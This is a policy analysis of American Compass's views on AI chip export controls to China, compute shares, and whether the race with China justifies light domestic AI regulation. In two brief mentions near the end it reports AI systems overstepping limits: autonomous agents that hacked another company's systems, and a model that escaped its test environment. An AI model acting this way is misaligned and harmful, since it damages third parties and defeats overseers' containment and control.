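Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the Biden administration's limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H200 performs about 989 trillion, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table applies the proposed limits to Nvidia's specifications for both chips.

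| Limit | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP above 4,800 | 2,368: allowed | 15,800: banned |
| TPP above 2,400 and performance density above 1.6 | 2,368: allowed | 15,800 and about 19: banned |
| Memory bandwidth above 1.4 TB/s | 4.0: banned | 4.8: banned |
| Interconnect bandwidth above 1.1 TB/s | 0.9: allowed | 0.9: allowed |
| Memory plus interconnect above 1.7 TB/s | 4.9: banned | 5.7: banned |

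The H20 is 32 points below the second processing limit, but its memory bandwidth still gets it banned. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory, and it matters because a language model has to read through its stored parameters for each word it produces. If those parameters take up 100 gigabytes, an H20 serving one user at a time could read them at most 40 times a second, and an H200 at most 48 times. The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's processing power but 83 percent of its speed at this task. A rule based only on processing power would not cover most of what makes the H20 useful.

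The proposal would ban both chips because they are data-centre chips, whether or not they exceed its limits. Those limits matter mainly for products such as high-end gaming cards, which buyers can also use for AI. American Compass says that its criteria "align closely" with existing controls, but a ban on all data-centre chips would include even old and weak ones.

Much of the equipment comes from abroad, so the second measure depends on the foreign direct product rule. This rule lets the Commerce Department restrict a sale between two foreign companies if the product relies on American technology. For example, Washington could forbid a Japanese company to supply a critical part for a lithography machine whose final buyer is in China. American Compass suggests giving allies time to adopt their own controls first, starting with narrow restrictions, and offering help with critical minerals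 in return. But it also says in the same paper that "the stakes are too high to wait" and that the administration can act alone. Governments that expect Washington to act alone have little reason to negotiate, and their companies have an incentive to design American parts out of their machines.

Location verification is a more modest tool. In the usual design, a chip replies to a signal from a computer at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. American Compass accepts that this would not stop smuggling by itself, but says it would show BIS where to investigate. It would not detect remote use, since a chip verified to be in Malaysia could still be serving a customer in Beijing.

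### How large is the American lead?

American Compass puts the US share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent and China's at 14 percent. That is a ratio of 5.4 to 1, yet in the same passage it claims that America has "ten times China's compute capacity". In testimony to Congress in January 2026, Cass used the more defensible figure of "five-fold".

Those shares describe machines already running. The gap in yearly production is much wider. American Compass estimates that the 2025 output of American-designed chips, most of them made in Taiwan, was equivalent to 3.67 million Nvidia B300s. Huawei made about 800,000 of its Ascend chips, including some 650,000 of the better 910C model. If one B300 is worth five 910Cs, as the group says, American output was at least 23 times as large. But the group also says that 300,000 910Cs match 100,000 of Nvidia's slightly older B200s, and at that three-to-one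 ratio American output was closer to 14 times as large. These figures compare production, and not all of the American chips stayed in America.

The stock figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI computing clusters. Epoch estimated that its data covered only 10–20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in early 2025. The ranking is probably right, but the exact shares could be far off, particularly if Chinese owners have become more secretive about their clusters since the controls began.

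In the Washington Post, Cass credited export controls with the shift in global compute towards the United States. He wrote that after the Biden administration banned AI chip exports to China in October 2022, the American share rose from 51 to 74 percent and China's fell from 33 to 14. China's total compute still grew if the world's increased by more than 2.4 times over the period, which it almost certainly did. American companies were also spending so much on data centres that other countries' shares would have fallen even without export controls.

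Export controls probably explain much of the fall in China's share, but Cass credits them with all of it. By Cass's own numbers, the rest of the world's share also fell, from 16 percent in 2022 to 12 percent, without the restrictions China faced. If China's share had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have ended near 25 percent. By this rough estimate, export controls and anything else specific to China, such as its economic slowdown, explain about 11 of the 19 points it lost.

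### The case for selling, and Cass's replies

American policy on chip sales to China has reversed more than once. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling the H20 there. It lifted the ban a few months later, in a deal that gave the government 15 percent of the revenue, and then agreed to allow sales of the far more powerful H200. The H200s would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

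Cass told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026 that the administration had "inexplicably reversed course". He opened with two sentences on denying adversaries access to advanced compute, then said they came from the administration's AI Action Plan. He asked Congress to intervene and called the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to tighten control over chip export licensing, "an important step forward".

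Supporters of chip sales argue first that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. They reason that if Chinese companies write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will have fewer customers and less money to improve its own. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get addicted to American technology. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

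American Compass answers that the CCP funds a domestic chip industry for political reasons, so losing sales to imports will not slow it. It also says that China can design its own chips, as American AI companies are already doing to avoid depending on Nvidia. Events in 2026 mostly support this reply. Beijing refused most H200 deliveries, and the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that it would rather build demand for Chinese chips. The refusals suggest that Chinese officials agree with Huang that imports would hurt their chipmakers, so they will not let his strategy work. His supporters can fairly reply that Beijing learned from Washington's repeated bans not to rely on American supply.

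The refusals also complicate American Compass's portrayal of China as desperate for these chips, which cited $16 billion of H20 orders in early 2025. Chinese companies evidently wanted the chips, but their government was willing to go without them.

The industry also says it needs Chinese profits to pay for research. Cass replied that chipmakers are among the world's most valuable companies and that investors are "gladly shoveling more money toward them". He is right about the licensed sales, which Nvidia gave up without expecting its revenue to suffer. The industry's argument is stronger against a ban on remote use. Critics of Nvidia say as much as 20 percent of its revenue comes from demand linked to China, much of it through data centres in other countries.

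A third argument for selling the chips is that China is catching up anyway, so America may as well profit in the meantime. Cass said that this contradicts the claim about dependence. The two are in tension, but someone could consistently believe that China will eventually catch up and that sales would delay it. His stronger reply is that American chips remain at least a generation ahead. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said much the same in 2025.

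Cass mocked the idea that the buyers are "just innocent social media companies" beyond the CCP's control. ByteDance and Tencent did get the first H200s that Beijing approved. Whether that matters depends on the premise about civilian and military use, and no new evidence on that premise emerged at the hearing.

### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of licensed chips had reached China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, so American caution was not the obvious reason for the low number. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import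 licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries. American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the Chinese mainland.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter before halting shipments. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. This is a small number for Nvidia, but it may have equalled more than a quarter of Huawei's 910C output for all of 2026, which the research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast in 2025 would be limited to 250,000–300,000 chips by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Other reports in 2025 had China aiming to triple its chip output, and James described homemade chips as cornering the Chinese market by August. However, a large market share doesn't prove large output,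 because Beijing has closed the market to competitors.

PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November. The halt became public five days later. Between those dates, BIS released a rule on remote access that moves policy somewhat closer to American Compass's first measure. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

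Exporters now need a licence to supply chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the processing power of about 760 H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It is weaker than the ban with no minimum that American Compass wanted, but it addresses remote access, which location verification would not.

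Congress was also close to acting. In July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that the Act had been added to the Senate's annual defence bill. It was one of three export control measures, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Another was the Chip Security Act, which American Compass cites in support of location verification. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but none of the three measures was yet law.

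The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would allow case-by-case licences for the H200, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. So the bill Cass endorsed would not prohibit the sales he testified against. Those sales stopped because Beijing did not want most of the chips and Nvidia gave up on the business.

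American Compass predicted that China would fall "further and further behind" if it was denied compute, as each generation of models needed more of it. That prediction has not yet had a fair test, because China was never fully cut off.

Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. A shortage of compute may also limit how many people and companies can use a country's best model more than it limits that model's quality. The remote-access rule should allow a better test of the claim that denial compounds over time. If the rule holds and the best Chinese models have not fallen further behind the best American ones by the end of 2027, the claim will look wrong, at least for the quality of the best models.

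## Whether the race with China justifies leaving AI companies unregulated

American Compass cites competition with China as a reason to stop American companies from selling advanced chips there, while others use it to argue that American governments shouldn't regulate AI companies at home. Both are versions of the race argument, the claim that rivalry with China should decide American AI policy. But someone can accept the case for chip controls and still want strict rules for American AI companies.

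Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (spring 2026) reports that technology companies have used the race argument for very different purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website attacking SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

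Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the race with China to argue for tighter export controls, while Nvidia said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, including in a request for looser copyright rules on training data.

None of this makes the argument false, and some of the people who make it surely believe it. Transformer discloses its own connections. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and also funded research groups that helped shape Biden's chip policy. But if the race can justify both selling chips and withholding them, policymakers need to define "winning" before they can use it to guide policy.

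### What the case for deregulation has to add

The case for chip controls depends on the claim that American chips help China compete. It doesn't depend on any view about how American companies should treat their customers, test their models or handle children's data. Getting from chip controls to deregulation takes three more claims:

1. Regulation would slow American AI substantially.
2. The American lead is small enough for the delay to matter.
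3. The country that moves fastest wins.

The first two claims depend on the rule and the size of the lead. As a rough guide,

months lost = s × T

where s is the share by which a rule slows progress and T is the number of months it is in force. A rule that slowed progress by 5 percent for two years would cost 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months. That would be 10 percent of a one-year lead but 40 percent of a three-month lead. A rule requiring parents to approve a child's chatbot account would have an s close to zero. A law that stopped companies from training any new model for six months could use up a short lead by itself.

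Rules about products sold in America also apply to Chinese products. If a Chinese chatbot needs the same parental approval as an American one, the rule gives it no advantage in the American market. The race argument is strongest against rules that restrict research and training, because Chinese companies can do both in China without following American law.

Trump's officials have given different accounts of the lead. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* opens with a clip of Scott Bessent saying China was "trailing substantially". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed the race was "very competitive", and used this to defend scrapping Biden's executive order on AI. Both could be right, since a country can have far more chips than its rival but only slightly better models.

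The race with China is used to argue both for chip controls and against regulating AI companies, but effective controls weaken the second argument. If they widen the American lead, the country can more easily absorb any delay that regulation causes. Cass believes the controls were working, which implies that the United States has more room for domestic rules than it would have without them.

The claim about speed is the weakest of the three. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power comes from using AI throughout the economy, and that China may already be years ahead at this. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan focuses on spreading the technology through industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Some Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI, and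 better models presumably help with deployment. But if deployment matters most, a rule that delays a new model by a month does less damage than a rule that keeps hospitals and factories from using existing models.

### What Cass and his colleagues think of AI

Cass began as a sceptic. In a newsletter that American Compass excerpted in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was new, he called it cool that the model "does math and writes code". He added that people who predicted human judgment would be replaced had a record of not understanding it.

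A few months later, just after OpenAI released its o3 model, he said he was still "deeply underwhelmed", according to American Compass. He called AI a general purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, whose full impact would take decades. He described these as "thoughts still in development" and asked for corrections. Abigail Ball responded with an essay called "Here's Why Oren Is Wrong About AI".

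American Compass recommended both sides of that argument as further reading for its podcast episode *What the AI Debate Gets Wrong with Colin Kahl*, apparently from 2025. Cass and Kahl, who had been Biden's undersecretary of defense for policy, discussed whether "winning" the technology race with China was even a sensible goal. Cass raised the question, but that doesn't show how he would answer it. Kahl's view is clearer from his mid-2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The Real AI Race*, which argues that America needs more than innovation to compete with China.

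Cass does not side with those who want to halt AI development either. In American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*, he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI would end in human extinction. Cass was sceptical, and pressed them on whether safeguards could work and how to weigh the downsides of stopping.

By February 2026 he sounded more impressed, saying in the Bateman and Cass interview that AI would have "dramatic effects throughout the economy", though he still expected it to spread slowly. Whether workers gained would depend on policies for labour, immigration and globalisation. He pointed out that the Industrial Revolution was a disaster for workers at first and went better for them once countries adopted employment laws and restricted child labour.

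This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since he had called AI a general purpose technology all along. But his early remark about maths and code looks worse after July 2026, when swarms of OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked into another company's systems (Barrett 2026, *Making Sense of AI Dread?*).

Someone with these doubts can consistently treat compute as decisive for national power. Electricity also took decades to spread, and a country with much less of it than its rivals would still have been weaker. Cass's *Trump's Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder* takes a growing American share of the world's compute as the sign that export controls are working.

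The doubts make the race less urgent, though. If most of the benefits arrive over decades, losing 1.2 months to a safety rule is trivial, and the country has time to correct bad rules. The same reasoning weakens the claim in American Compass's chip paper that the stakes are too high to wait for allies. Cass could answer that an early lead in compute grows over time, but then he would need to explain why the technology it supports will spread so slowly.

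Cass discussed domestic regulation most directly in a 2025 conversation about AI and workers that American Compass published. He noted that some economists now think the country should have adopted globalisation more gradually, and asked whether it would "ever be a good idea to use regulation" to slow AI too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted better data first and worried that rules would grow into a thicket, as he thought they had in nuclear power. Matt Sigelman, who runs the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, objected that slowing AI's use would disadvantage American industry against foreign firms, and gave DeepSeek as an example.

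Sigelman's objection is stronger than the usual race argument because it doesn't depend on either country eventually winning the race. A factory that adopts AI late can lose orders to a Chinese factory whichever country has the best model. But he was a guest, so this isn't an American Compass position. Cass did not rebut him but replied, "Well instead of regulation, then," and turned to the power of workers.

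Chris Griswold, the group's policy director, gave a partial answer. He said the effects depend on whether companies use AI to produce more or to cut staff. He also said companies invest more when workers have a say, citing research suggesting that workers on corporate boards push for larger and smarter investments. If so, giving workers a say could help American industry compete, although companies that have to consult workers may be slower to adopt new tools.

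### What the public thinks of the race

American Compass (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans in May with the polling company YouGov. In its summary, 54 percent consider winning the AI race very or somewhat important, but the figures in its chart, 32 and 18 percent, add up to 50 percent. A quarter chose "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". That option combines two claims, so respondents who don't see AI as a race and also doubt that everyone benefits had no obvious choice.

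Among people who wanted to ban all chip sales to China, 44 percent found the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government the most persuasive argument, while 17 percent chose the race with China. This is more evidence that the case for chip controls can be made without the race argument. The published results include no question about regulating American AI companies.

### Should Washington override the states?

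The main fight over domestic rules has been about preemption, meaning federal action that overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research group, they renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to broadband funding before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The moratorium would have displaced most state laws aimed at AI without putting federal rules in their place. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argued that states are where the country can test and compare different rules. Hours after it was published that December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation.

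American Compass has made no known statement for or against the moratorium. Its May 2026 brief on child safety came out after the December order and the White House's March 2026 framework on AI, but takes no position on either. The brief approves of several state laws on app stores and pornography, but these are not AI laws, so this is little evidence of the group's view of preemption. Cass endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act in 2026, but that bill concerns chip exports. His group's view of the year's broader bills to regulate AI developers is unclear.

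Other organisations on the right do have positions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that state AI rules endanger the American lead. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer contrasts Europe's "regulate-first" philosophy with America's "try-first" one. He fears that states are importing the European approach in forms that could be even more costly and confusing than Europe's own, with consequences for "geopolitical competitiveness" and national security.

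Fifty different sets of rules could be expensive, especially for small companies. But this supports one national standard as much as it supports having no rules, and it doesn't show that the cost would be large enough to lose a lead over China. R Street Institute has opposed heavy federal rules too. In *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), it attacks a bill that it says envisions "comprehensive government control over AI".

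Writers at the Heritage Foundation, a much larger conservative think tank, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, opposed the moratorium while it was before Congress. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, treated the race as a reason to regulate AI companies. She argued that China can order people to use AI, but America has to persuade them, and people don't use what they don't trust. She wants Congress to pass federal standards before it overrides conflicting state laws.

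Dorsey relies mostly on surveys. In one, 83 percent of people in China considered AI products more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent in the United States. In another, 81 percent of respondents said laws on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI. These figures show that many people want rules, but not that they would use AI more if they got them. Clark said in the American Compass discussion that AI had reached in two years the level of adoption that took the internet five. If he is right, Dorsey's claim that "scale without trust fails to scale at all" is too strong.

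Trust probably matters more in hospitals and schools, where a serious failure can end a whole programme, than it does for someone drafting an email. Comparing AI use by similar organisations in states with and without AI laws would test both Dorsey's and Thierer's claims better than surveys or warnings about Europe. Dorsey's order of events has the practical advantage that Americans would not lose state protections while waiting for federal ones that might never arrive.

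Congress may soon have to decide whether to regulate AI companies. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November elections, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI heavily but would have to get their bills past a president who prefers light regulation.

### Does American Compass's distrust of profit apply at home?

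American Compass's case against China starts from the premise that profit and the public interest can diverge. That premise applies as much to a company that profits by keeping a lonely 13-year-old talking to a chatbot as it does to Apple's agreement with Beijing. It doesn't show that any particular rule would do more good than harm, but it does rule out assuming that AI companies will serve the national interest if the government leaves them alone.

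Brad Littlejohn, the group's director of programs and education, came close to saying this in February 2025. In *An America First agenda for AI?*, a column for the Christian magazine WORLD, he asked whether American dominance in AI was "a national security imperative or a market imperative". He thought a true America First policy would put the national interest above the market, but doubted the administration was ready for that, with technology executives seeking access to the president. He wanted rules that steered AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them, and separate rules to protect children.

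Littlejohn took the race seriously, comparing it with the nuclear arms race and accepting that too much worry about safety could have dire consequences. But he pointed out that the United States had tightly controlled even private nuclear power. Clark used the same industry as a warning that strict rules can hold back civilian technology. Both have a point, because America regulated nuclear power strictly without losing the arms race, but the civilian industry could still suffer. Cass expects AI to matter mainly through its use across the economy, so Clark's warning deserves more weight than the arms race comparison suggests.

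The column was Littlejohn's own, but the group has since published similar arguments about schools and children. A one-page brief from American Compass (2025) says technology companies' financial incentives "must be aligned with the right outcomes", and complains that 80 percent of educational apps send students' data to advertisers and data firms. It also answers the objection that schools must embrace AI or the country will be "left behind", arguing that rushing AI into every task could weaken the creativity and critical thinking students will need in an AI-driven economy. This is the closest the group comes to rejecting the race as a reason for loose rules at home, and it applies only to schools.

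Littlejohn's 2025 American Compass paper, *Teaching to the Tech*, goes further and says that high standards for companies selling AI to schools "will spur innovation". That is plausible when companies must meet a public body's standards to make a sale, but less so for a laboratory training a new model, which has no such customer waiting.

Littlejohn's May 2026 brief for American Compass proposes the most detailed rules. It supports the App Store Accountability Act, which would make Apple and Google link children's accounts to a parent's and get the parent's consent for every download. It would also raise the age at which children can agree to data collection from 13 to at least 16, and extend the law to AI systems that train on children's data. Apple and Google already keep data on users' ages, according to the brief, so the consent rule should cost them little and would hardly slow AI research.

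In the brief, American Compass urges Congress to reject a rival bill that Apple and Google support, because the bill relies on voluntary self-regulation. Google helped pay for the group's 2025 gala, so this opposition is some evidence that sponsorship has not softened American Compass's positions.

These proposals cover children's access to technology and how companies treat their data, but not the testing of powerful models or who should be liable when one causes serious harm. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a separate think tank, extends the argument to those models in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He cites an Anthropic model that escaped its test environment and calls for rules on transparency, accountability and fair access. Littlejohn's brief quotes Thayer's legal work on app stores, but that doesn't mean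 American Compass shares his views on AI models.

The group's premise would support the extension. A company that releases a model early keeps the extra revenue, but if the model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, much of the harm may fall on other people. The value of a testing rule would still depend on how many such dangers it caught and how long it delayed each release. American Compass has proposed no such rule in its work on chips, schools or child safety.
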